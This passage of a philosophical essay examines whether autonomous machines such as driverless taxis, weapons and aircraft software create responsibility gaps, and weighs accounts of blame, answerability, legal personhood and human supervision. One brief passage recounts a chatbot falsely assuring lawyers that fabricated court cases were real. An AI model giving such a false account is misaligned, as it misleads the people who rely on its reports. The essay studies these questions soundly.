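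Voids also occur in real life-or-death procedures. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) points out that if the board refuses, the governor can't save the prisoner, but the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life by agreeing, because the governor could still have refused. If the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible by the paper's test.

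A simple way to remove voids is to give everyone a veto over the dangerous action. If all three people had to approve the taxi software, any of them could have stopped it. But all three would then be responsible, and each could blame the others. Letting one person decide removes both problems, and in some settings it is the only way to do so. Jiang and Naumov cite a proof by Braham and van Hees about groups whose members rank options simultaneously against fixed criteria. If such a procedure leaves no voids and doesn't make different people responsible for different aspects of the result, one person must be deciding alone. Jiang and Naumov stress that this holds only for particular kinds of procedure. Relying on one person would also be a serious drawback if three people catch more errors than one, even though it makes clear who is responsible.

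These results concern who could have prevented an outcome, which is different from who deserves blame. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a truck hits his car from behind. Under their test, the driver is responsible because he could have kept going, and the trucker is not because he could no longer stop. Most people would first want to know whether the trucker had been following too closely. A safety officer who approves software without reading the test results is careless, even if two colleagues would have approved it anyway.

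### A theorem about people and AI agents

*The Accountability Horizon* tries to prove that responsibility can run out when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. It sets four requirements for dividing up responsibility:

- Only those who affected the outcome may bear any.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome that he or she could have foreseen, given his or her own action.
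- At least one share must be more than trivial.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The paper measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how much of what it believes is inaccessible to the supervisor. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop that includes both humans and AI. The paper argues that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The members' shares of responsibility can then total at most *n*(1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this limit is less than 1, and the requirements conflict. With three members and Λ = 0.7, the shares total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to nobody.

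The theorem also assumes that each AI agent mixes human-aligned behavior with its own, that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that the connections stay fixed. In the paper's hospital example, a physician and two AI systems form a loop with a Λ of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667. The paper's tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups check that the mathematics is consistent but don't establish whether real organizations fit it.

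There are good reasons to doubt that a person's share of responsibility for a harm is limited to the probability they could foresee, or that everyone's shares must add up to 1. The limit gives the wrong result even in cases without AI. If a drunk driver had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone and did so, the driver's share could be at most 0.001, although nobody else was involved. Shares also need not add up to 1, because two people who push a man off a bridge together can each be fully to blame.

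The theorem also leaves out whoever built the loop. On the 737 MAX, the pilots and the software formed a loop in which the pilots pulled the nose up and the program pushed it down again. Yet Boeing affected the outcome from outside the loop by designing the program and deciding what to tell pilots. The paper treats the design of the loop's members as fixed, so outcomes can depend only on those members. In a real organization, someone chose that design and usually could have changed it.

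### Responsibility for the procedure and the organization

This suggests the main reply to the problem of many hands, which is that people can be responsible for the procedure even when nobody could have prevented the particular outcome. Whoever decided that two approvals were enough to release the taxi software could have required three. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one, and the chair is responsible if they forgot to. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, the search for who is responsible has to move up another level.

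The reply is strongest when the flaw in the procedure was foreseeable. AECL had no effective system for following up reports of accidents, and its managers didn't need to predict the Tyler error to know that a maker of radiotherapy machines should have such a system. The reply is weaker if the designers chose a sensible procedure that happened to fail, or if the procedure developed over many years without anyone choosing it.

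An organization may also be responsible as a group. In the taxi case, any two of the three approvers could have stopped the release by refusing together, so formal accounts of group responsibility can hold them jointly responsible. Jiang and Naumov object that this lets each member blame the others. A company presents a stronger case for group responsibility than any two employees do, because it has procedures for collecting information, making decisions and correcting mistakes, and it persists when employees leave. AECL could be at fault for failing to connect reports that different employees had received, even if no employee had seen them all.

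Blaming an organization need not excuse the people in it, but it can make it easier to stop looking for the individuals responsible. Paul Njoroge lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the second 737 MAX crash. After a hearing on the dropped charge, he said there would be no meaningful accountability without a trial (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). A trial of the company might not have led to anyone's punishment, but it could have made witnesses explain in public who knew what, and when.

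## Do people remain responsible for what their machines do?

Many philosophers reject the argument for responsibility gaps, but they disagree about where it fails. Some hold the people who deploy a machine responsible for the risk they took, whatever the machine then did. Others accept that a machine can leave a gap and look for someone who could take responsibility. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that society should leave some gaps open on purpose, which is a less popular view. In the pedestrian case, the woman's family could hold different people responsible under different views, and under some they could hold nobody responsible.

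### Responsibility for taking a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control and asks what a person has to control. Under his demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in every relevantly similar situation and it would not happen without that order.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The commander did not control that bombing, since the same order in a similar situation might have led to a different attack or to none. But the commander did control whether the drone flew, and therefore whether it might bomb someone. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and argues that controlling it gives the commander enough control to be responsible. He thinks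 the commander also knew enough to be responsible, because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes and armed forces test how often they do.

Himmelreich's most persuasive example involves no AI. A killer has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer can't control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. Himmelreich says that, strictly speaking, this responsibility rests on control over the death of one captive or the other, not over the death of the one who actually died. That sounds odd, but it does little to weaken his argument, because we can still condemn the killer just as harshly.

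The developer of the driverless taxi and the company that runs it are in a similar position to the commander. They controlled whether the car was on the street, but not whether it would kill this woman. So they controlled only whether a taxi would go out and either kill someone or not. That describes every taxi trip, including those with human drivers, so control over it can't show that anybody did wrong. Himmelreich mostly claims that such people are answerable. He compares them to the head of a mountain rescue team who orders a risky attempt in which the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team must explain the decision, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless.

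Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, go further and argue that people can be responsible for harm even if they cannot control events once they are under way. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. They hold the driver responsible, despite being unable to steer, because the driver knew about the risk, weighed it and got into the car anyway. They apply the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and a person riding in an autonomous car, since both know what kinds of accidents can happen. They allow that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

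The epilepsy example works largely because the driver seems reckless. If she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had cleared her to drive, the accident would look much more like bad luck. Blaming the person in the car also gives the wrong answer for the taxi. The passenger knew that cars sometimes hit people but could do nothing to make this one safer. The company that sent it out is much more like the driver with epilepsy.

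### When the risk was reasonable

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that children sometimes leave a responsibility gap. For example, when two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But somebody arms child soldiers, so Simpson and Müller hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants responsible for what the children in his force did. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets him drive off alone is negligent, however close the learner is to passing the test.

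Simpson and Müller adapt an idea from engineering, the *tolerance level*, to cases like that of a developer that tests its cars thoroughly. The tolerance level is how reliable a system ought to be, given what it would cost to make it safer, how much harm a failure would do and who would suffer it. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck despite a posted limit of 5 tons, the truck driver is responsible. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that people expect it only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. And if the legal standard was too lax and the engineer had no reason to know it, the public is responsible.

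In this respect the taxi is more like a drug than a bridge. Suppose the standard for a malaria drug is that it causes hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. Only the results for many patients can show whether the drug meets that standard. Even if it does, Simpson and Müller regard the maker as responsible for the hallucinations, since the maker knowingly sells something that can do serious harm, but they don't think the maker deserves blame. They call this a "blameworthiness gap". Likewise, if the taxis' overall record is good enough, the developer would be responsible for the woman's death but not to blame for it.

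However, a good overall record can hide a serious fault. If the tolerance level only limited the failure rate, engineers who knew about the failure to swerve and left it in place would escape blame. A fair test of blame would also require the developer to look for such faults and repair the ones it finds.

*Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, credits Köhler, Roughley and Sauer with a useful account of what a responsibility gap would be, though they deny that technology creates such gaps. On their account, a gap is a mismatch between how far it seems fitting to hold people to account and how far anyone can fairly be held accountable. A gap can therefore be partial, and there is none if it was never fitting to blame anyone.

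Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, draws roughly that conclusion. As Danaher summarizes the argument, either we can trace responsibility to some human, which fills the supposed gap, or we can't, and the demand for someone to blame is illegitimate. This argument is incomplete, because people who believe in the gap already agree that nobody is a fair target for blame, and that is what they are complaining about. Tigard has to show that their complaint is confused, like wanting to blame someone for a storm.

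Himmelreich offers a way to tell the two apart. On his definition, there is a responsibility gap only if a human who had done what the machine did would have been responsible. A pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal, so Sparrow's aircraft meets this condition. The taxi probably does not, at least for blame. Few people would blame a human driver who braked hard but failed to swerve when a woman stepped out from between two vans. It is fair to expect more of a machine that detected her at once and can't panic, but that expectation is about how well the developer should have built it, and the developer can meet or fail it like any other manufacturer.

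### The machine as a subordinate

The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares people and machines to teams in which some members work under the authority of others. As Danaher explains, Nyholm thinks we can be responsible for machines we supervise and direct much as we are for people who work under us, even if we don't control the immediate causes of what they do. Other writers have compared robots to trained animals for the same purpose.

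This helps identify whom the family should approach. The taxi's passenger chose the destination but had no authority over how the car drove. The supervisors are the people at the developer and the taxi company who could change the software, restrict where the cars go or take them off the road. That role makes them the right people to ask, but it doesn't make them guilty of anything. Himmelreich points out that Nyholm says he has not worked out a full theory.

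Unlike a soldier, a machine can't bear blame. When a soldier commits a crime against orders, much of the blame usually stays with the soldier, and the officer is responsible mainly for poor training or supervision. When a machine causes the harm, either the officer takes on the share of blame a soldier would have borne, despite having done nothing more to deserve it, or nobody does. Sparrow could therefore accept everything Nyholm says about supervision and still argue that there is a responsibility gap.

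### An answer without fault

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that this driver owes the child's parents an answer because he caused the death and already had a duty to guard against such deaths. The answer can be as short as telling them that he took care, that it wasn't enough and that he is sorry. But if he treated the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them a second time.

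Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If we fail to do what we had reason to do, even justifiably, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and couldn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologize. The driver can no longer spare the child, so the next best thing is to answer to the parents. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which a blameless accident doesn't. Kiener offers his argument as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, and concedes that it is not a proof.

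If software is driving the lorry, many more people meet Kiener's two conditions. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-efficient tires that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do, and both must answer for it. So must the testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. Kiener concludes that AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. The family can't realistically question everyone, and picking one person would be arbitrary.

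The woman's family would gain a lot from this, because the engineers who trained the software, the people who tested it, the company that sent the car out and perhaps the regulator would all have to explain themselves. The passenger would not, having had no duty to watch the road. But the family would have no one to blame unless the answers revealed a fault. Kiener challenges defenders of the gap to explain why anyone would need blame if people reliably answered for what they did. Sparrow could reply that an explanation seems a feeble response to the killing of prisoners in war. A reply is harder to find for an accident in which everybody was careful.

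### Can someone volunteer for the blame?

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high standing should accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. The developer's chief executive could do the same for the taxi by signing a public promise before its first trip. The woman's family would then at least know whom to hold responsible.

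*Responsibility Gaps* reports a dilemma that Kiener raised in 2022 for proposals of this kind. If the executive isn't blameworthy, agreeing to accept blame can't make her so, and if she is, there was no gap for her to fill. This seems right about blame, since her signature can't make it true that she acted badly, but it seems less damaging to the rest of the proposal. A guarantor can take on a friend's debt without having borrowed anything, and an executive who signs can likewise take on duties to explain, apologize, pay or resign.

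It could still affect what she deserves, depending on the powers that come with it. If she could demand the test results and stop the release, but signed without reading the results, she would deserve blame for carelessness, as any other manager would. If she has no such powers, the company has hired her only as a scapegoat.

Kiener prefers to let people take responsibility after a harm has occurred. Developing a proposal by the philosopher David Enoch, he argued that a suitably placed person can become responsible for a harm simply by declaring that they are. The obvious objection is that nobody can create responsibility by claiming it. In his 2024 paper, Kiener replies that the declaration need not create responsibility, because everyone who meets his two conditions is already answerable. The person who steps forward gives the family permission to hold him or her to account, so the family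 no longer has to single someone out arbitrarily. This claim is more modest, and it barely addresses blame. Enoch himself doesn't believe that anyone can choose to accept blame.

It also matters who apologizes. *Responsibility Gaps* doubts that it counts as a genuine apology when, for example, a new chief executive apologizes for something the company did before she arrived. The family might reasonably prefer to hear from the engineers, who know more about the car. A well-timed apology from the chief executive could even discourage people from questioning anyone else.

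Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, treats taking responsibility as a duty and bases it on what he calls *moral entanglement*. People can be so closely connected to a harm that they ought to make amends for it, even if they are not to blame. This plausibly applies to the engineers who shaped how the taxi drives, since the car did what their work had led it to do. It would explain why an engineer who felt nothing on reading the crash report would seem callous. But it is hard to say how close the connection must be. The passenger's request brought the car to that street, and many passengers would feel terrible about the crash, but few people would say the passenger owes the family amends. Kiener draws a clearer line by requiring that a person already had a duty to guard against the harm.

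### Gaps worth keeping

Danaher starts from *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict so badly that something of moral importance is lost whatever we decide. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Danaher thinks such choices are common and that we cope with them in three ways. We can persuade ourselves that there was no real conflict, let someone else decide, or decide ourselves and live with the guilt and blame. Letting other people decide moves the distress onto them, and that burden can be heavy. Facebook's content moderators, for example, have described being traumatized by their work. A machine feels no distress, so if we let it decide and don't then look for a human to blame, nobody has to carry the burden.

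He recommends this only for tragic choices and for systems we have reason to trust. People who always delegated might lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

One objection is that somebody still chose to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget among treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be the right decision even if the outcome is bad. People send a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, to separate themselves from the decision. He adds that the managers did not deserve much blame in the first place, because there was no good way to choose.

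A more serious worry is that companies will abuse the idea. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's own responsibility by handing decisions to something else. Their example is Facebook, which cited the complexity of its recommendation algorithm when people discovered that it had enabled anti-Semitic advertising. Facebook had chosen the algorithm, which saved it the cost of having people approve the ads. Danaher agrees that bad actors could falsely claim to face tragic choices. He wants open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone decides to delegate it.

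That safeguard fits poorly with his answer to another objection. Programmers often have to spell out trade-offs that human decision-makers leave vague, so a machine might make a tragic choice more obvious and harder to bear. Danaher responds that we can sometimes prefer systems whose trade-offs are opaque. But if nobody can see how a system weighs one life against another, it is hard to check afterwards whether the choice was tragic or the company was just saving money.

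Danaher's argument doesn't cover the pedestrian case, because the oncoming lane was empty and saving the woman would have required no sacrifice. If a cyclist had been coming the other way, a driver with half a second to decide might have faced a tragic choice. But the developer had months to make that choice and a commercial interest in how its cars treated passengers and pedestrians, so relieving it of the burden of choosing seems less humane than sparing a doctor.

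Lauwaert and Oimann make a milder case for tolerating responsibility gaps. They note that blame serves partly to prevent further harm, which engineers can often do by repairing the software. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, but a funeral does so too. The first point is good, but the second is less convincing because a funeral doesn't require the company that sent out the car to affirm the victim's worth.

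### An old problem with a new name

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew had left doors open, and an inquiry found the company extremely sloppy. The philosopher Philip Pettit used the disaster to illustrate a shortfall in responsibility, because the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what might seem an appropriate penalty. Lauwaert and Oimann think that several people were responsible and that the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what. So philosophers can disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap even when they agree on the facts and no AI is involved.

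In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that the dispute over AI repeats older disputes about responsibility in general. One of these disputes is about the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude, through which people hold one another responsible. It helps explain the stalemate over the taxi. A careful developer isn't responsible for the woman's death if being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, but is responsible if it can also mean owing her family an explanation.

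Cognitive science adds another reason to doubt that the gap is special to AI. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite evidence that people often have limited insight into their own actions and limited control over them. AI can make both problems worse, but it did not create them. If a lack of full knowledge and control were always an excuse, it would excuse much ordinary human wrongdoing.

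Other critics blame the word "autonomous". As Lauwaert and Oimann point out, it can mean either running without human intervention or weighing considerations and deciding, and only the second matters for responsibility. People can easily slide from the first meaning to the second and so treat the machine as the one who decided. Peter Königs, whom *Responsibility Gaps* quotes, calls the gap a "philosophical mirage" because the harms result from recklessness or malice by developers or users. The 2026 paper *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* also focuses on the goals that people set.

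Much of this applies to the taxi. Saying that the car "decided" to stay in its lane leaves out the people who chose its training data, set how fast it would pass parked vans and judged when it was ready for the street. But the fact that people made these choices doesn't show that any of them was bad, and Königs's claim is too strong if it means that someone must always have been reckless.

### Which premise fails?

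According to the gap argument, people deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee (premise 1), and some machines act in ways people cannot control or foresee (premise 2). It follows that careful people deserve no blame for what such machines do. Few replies dispute this conclusion directly. Most either point to carelessness, which the argument already excludes, or deny that deaths involving no carelessness call for blame (premise 5).

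| Reply | What it rejects | What it implies in the pedestrian case |
|---|---|---|
| Himmelreich | Premise 2, if it means that people lose control of the risk as well as of the particular harm | The developer and the taxi company must answer for the risk |
| Nyholm | Premise 2, since supervisors keep a kind of control | Whoever could change or withdraw the software is responsible |
| Lauwaert and Oimann | Premise 1, since knowingly taking a risk can be enough without control | Whoever knowingly took the risk is responsible |
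| Champagne and Tonkens | Premise 1, if acceptance can replace control | An executive who agreed in advance is responsible |
| Simpson and Müller, Tigard | Premise 5 | Nobody is to blame if the risk was reasonable and the precautions were good |
| Kiener | Premise 5, since the harm calls for an answer before it calls for blame | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to prevent such deaths must answer |
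| Goetze | No premise; adds a duty to make amends | The engineers should take responsibility |
| Danaher | No premise; denies that a gap is always bad | Little, because the choice was not tragic |

None of these replies depends on rejecting premise 4, that the machine itself can't deserve blame, although Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility might apply to some machines.

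## Could the machine itself be responsible?

If the driverless taxi itself deserved blame for the woman's death in the pedestrian case, there would be no responsibility gap to explain. Few philosophers think any existing machine can deserve blame, but philosophers disagree about whether a future machine could and what it would need to do so.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for holding anything responsible. It must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control which option it takes. The taxi arguably had the information and the control, since it detected the woman at once and nothing stopped it from swerving. But it lacked the capacity for judgment, because its software favored one maneuver over another without treating either as wrong.

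List also warns against concluding that the machine is to blame just because blaming it would close the gap. When a hurricane destroys a town and no human is at fault, nobody thinks the hurricane must be responsible.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count far more things as moral agents. They require a system to be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state), but not to have free will, feelings or a mind. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. The taxi's threshold might be never hitting a pedestrian when there is a safe alternative, in which case one such collision would make it evil.

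The answer depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features of the system an observer chooses to track. This makes the taxi hard to classify. If its software is fixed between updates, it doesn't adapt during a single night, but its driving does change over a year, although engineers make the changes. It would be odd if the taxi's moral status depended on which period we considered.

Floridi and Sanders then separate accountability from responsibility. They compare machines to dogs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a good action, and we correct or punish dogs that behave badly, but we don't hold them morally responsible. Likewise, engineers can modify or delete a program that does harm. Floridi and Sanders think this distinction would reduce the pressure to always find a guilty human, which might spare some innocent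 people from blame.

Accountability of this kind offers the woman's family very little. Deleting the taxi's software explains nothing to them, and mechanics replace worn brakes without holding them accountable. The comparison with dogs also points to human responsibility, because when a dog bites a child, the parents want to know why its owner let it loose. Deborah Johnson objects that treating computers as independent moral agents disconnects them from the people who create and use them. People still have to decide that a program is bad enough to delete, and to make amends.

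### The comparison with companies

List requires more of a machine than Floridi and Sanders do. His model is the company, which many people are willing to blame even though it has no body or feelings. A well-organized company can judge what is permissible, for example through an ethics committee, and change its plans when outsiders give it good reasons. Pettit calls such a company "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why a machine running on electronic hardware couldn't be conversable too. He describes companies as AI systems that run on people instead of computers.

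Unlike a machine, a company has human members, and they do the objecting when its ethics committee opposes a plan. If the company's conscience comes from them, a machine has no such source. List replies that it doesn't matter how a company responds to moral reasons, as long as the company as a whole does respond, so a machine would simply need another mechanism. That answers the objection in principle, but it leaves open whether anyone can build the mechanism, and List doesn't claim that anyone has.

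Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Users now routinely change what a chatbot does by arguing with it, so conversation itself is no longer the difficulty. But a fluent justification may have little to do with whether a claim is true. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, recalls the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real. It said they were, but the cases did not exist.

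List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over full responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. He thinks driverless cars need some moral judgment because nobody can specify every situation in advance, such as a choice between hitting a child and swerving into a parked car's mirror. Engineers could program moral rules into the car, which makes its behavior easier to verify but requires someone to write the rules down. They could also train it on thousands of traffic situations labeled with the morally best response. That may come closer to human judgment, but it is harder to check beforehand.

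*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral machines is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also doubts that a transfer agreement can fill a responsibility gap unless there is an independent reason to hold the group behind the machine responsible. The executive who signs for the taxi in advance raises a similar problem, because her signature can't make her guilty.

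### Objections to blaming machines

Sparrow objects that nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer, and Peter Asaro agrees. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* extends the point to praise and censure, which are rational only toward beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

Courts do fine companies, though, and companies don't suffer. Sparrow could reply that a fine hurts people, since shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. A fine on the taxi would likewise punish its owner. A more sophisticated machine might drive more carefully to avoid fines. Punishment would then deter it without making it suffer, but the woman's family would hardly feel that the machine had got what it deserved.

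Véliz objects that machines lack the understanding that moral agency requires. She imagines "moral zombies", creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. They give to charity and betray their friends without empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that they could not be moral agents, because understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy groceries, but her struggle with them would not be a reason *for the robot* to help.

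List disagrees. He thinks responsibility depends on what a system can do, and that consciousness matters instead for whether the system's own interests count. Véliz's view would also imply that companies can't be moral agents in their own right, which some people would happily accept. List and Véliz may each be right about a different kind of responsibility. A machine that met List's conditions might be able to answer for a decision by explaining it and changing course. But people who blame someone usually also want remorse, which a machine without feelings couldn't have.

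Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a machine's capacities come from engineering and programming, which undermines the autonomy that moral agency requires. Johnson similarly argues that a computer's purposes always reflect those of its designers and users. But people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. List, like Sparrow, compares a machine's makers to the parents of grown children, although parents don't design their children. The taxi falls between a fully designed machine and a child, because its engineers chose the goal of safe driving but nobody chose its preference for braking. Even if Johnson is right that the taxi's purposes come from people, those people weren't necessarily careless.

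Joanna Bryson accepts that engineers might one day build a machine with every capacity a moral agent needs, but argues that they shouldn't. She defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible. Since people decide both what to build and what to deem responsible, she sees no coherent reason to create machines that compete with us for moral standing. Her view may still leave room for cars that make ethical decisions. In 2006 James Moor distinguished "explicit" ethical agents, which work out the right action from an ethical model, from "full" ones, which can also justify their judgments much as people do. Véliz thinks a machine can't be an explicit agent without being a full one, but if Moor's distinction holds, a car could give proper weight to a child's life without our having to hold it responsible.

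Sarma's own objection concerns today's language models and doesn't mention feelings. Sarma argues that a system is governed by norms only if it treats some boundaries as absolute and stops when it is about to cross one. When instruments contradict each other, a human pilot recognizes that continuing is impermissible, whereas an autopilot keeps calculating. Developers train language models on a single score that combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other values, so Sarma concludes that everything such a model does is a trade-off.

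This is too quick an inference from how developers train a system to what the system is like afterwards. Natural selection also favored our ancestors by a single standard, roughly how many descendants they left, and it produced people who refuse to do some things no matter what they stand to gain or lose. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether training has produced anything similar in a language model, because the use of a single score doesn't settle it.

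Some of these objections would disappear if the technology changed enough:

| Objection | Could new technology answer it? |
|---|---|
| A machine can't suffer punishment | Yes, if it could suffer, but then sending it into danger in a person's place might wrong it |
| It lacks sentience | Possibly. Véliz suspects that it would need a body like ours; List thinks brain-like hardware might be enough |
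| Its aims come from its makers | Not if people design it. List mentions programs that might evolve with no human designer |
| Its training turns all values into one score | Yes, with a different design |
| Society should not build responsible machines | No, because Bryson already assumes that the technology might work |

### Electronic persons

Legal personhood is a separate matter. A university is a legal person because it needs to own buildings and employ staff, not because anyone thinks it has feelings. List proposes giving AI systems legal personhood only if it serves beings that matter in their own right, mainly humans. In 2021 he suspected it would not yet serve them.

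In 2017 a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to explore a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters said this would merely put robots on a par with companies and let people insure them individually. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do and that companies were a poor model, because a company has people behind it who direct it. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, said manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

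Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognize AI, animals, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property and make owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. Declaring AI nonsentient has little bearing on legal personhood, since companies are legal persons and aren't sentient either. Making owners or users responsible matters more, because victims would then know whom to sue.

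The Catholic Church has taken a similar position. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his encyclical of May 2026, Leo XIV says that AI systems have no moral conscience and don't bear responsibility for consequences. In a speech to AI experts at the Vatican on October 30, 2026 (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*), he warned that granting AI rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility. People who suffer harm would have to "confront a faceless entity", in the English wording of Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He also called for independent oversight and appropriate remedies for any harm.

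Even someone who disagrees with the Pope about what machines are, and expects them to become conscious, could share his worry that companies will hide behind them. List replies that making a company a legal person doesn't absolve its directors and managers, and that the people who operate, authorize or design an AI system would likewise remain responsible for their part. That is true in principle, but in the 737 MAX case Boeing paid large sums and no individual was convicted, which gives some support to the Pope. If the airplane's software had also been a legal person, victims would have had one more entity between them and the people who made the decisions.

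### Compensation without blame

Suppose the law made every driverless taxi an electronic person with its own insurance. The woman's family could sue the taxi, and the insurer would pay without anyone having to decide whether the taxi deserved blame. A machine could therefore compensate victims without bearing any blame. But the money would come from the taxi company, which pays the premiums. A law that made the company itself pay, or buy insurance, would give the family the same amount.

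Electronic personhood could also leave the family worse off. If the taxi had $1 million in assets and insurance and a court awarded the family $5 million, they could collect only $1 million unless they could also sue the company. The company would also have less reason to make its cars safer if its losses stopped at $1 million. Legislators could prevent this by requiring enough insurance or keeping the company liable, but keeping the company liable would remove most of the reason for making the taxi a person.

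The law may be able to assign liability for a machine's actions even if the machine is not a person or a moral agent. A reviewer of List's paper pointed out that courts judge negligence by an objective standard, regardless of the defendant's state of mind. An AI system could fall short of that standard while serving its owner's purposes, and the owner could then be liable, much as an employer is for an employee.

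The case for legal personhood is strongest when a machine has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it does harm, there may be nobody to sue. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, mainly so that people would have duties toward it. The ownerless agent would instead need duties toward people, and an official registration or cryptographic identity so that courts could find it.

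The paper's model for this is the arrest of ships. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so maritime law allows a claim against the ship itself. If nobody comes to court to defend the ship and settle the claim, the court can sell it and pay the victim. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison with a ship fits an agent's money better than its software. A ship is valuable, hard to hide and impossible to copy, and its owner usually wants it back. An arrested program may have copies running elsewhere, and if it has no owner, arresting it would not push anyone to settle. The victim could collect only what the agent had, which might be nothing. Requiring a deposit before anyone released such an agent would help, but a person or company would have to pay it.

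## Does adding a human supervisor preserve responsibility?

Legislators, armies and companies that worry about who will answer for a machine mostly propose keeping a person in charge of it. A human supervisor should prevent a responsibility gap by ensuring that somebody has control when harm happens, but only if the supervisor can notice the machine's mistakes and correct them in time. A supervisor who cannot do this will not prevent the harm and may be blamed for it anyway.

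### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons began to demand *meaningful human control* before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of it. They point out that a person can be present and ready to press the button but still lack the information, options or state of mind to make a difference. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

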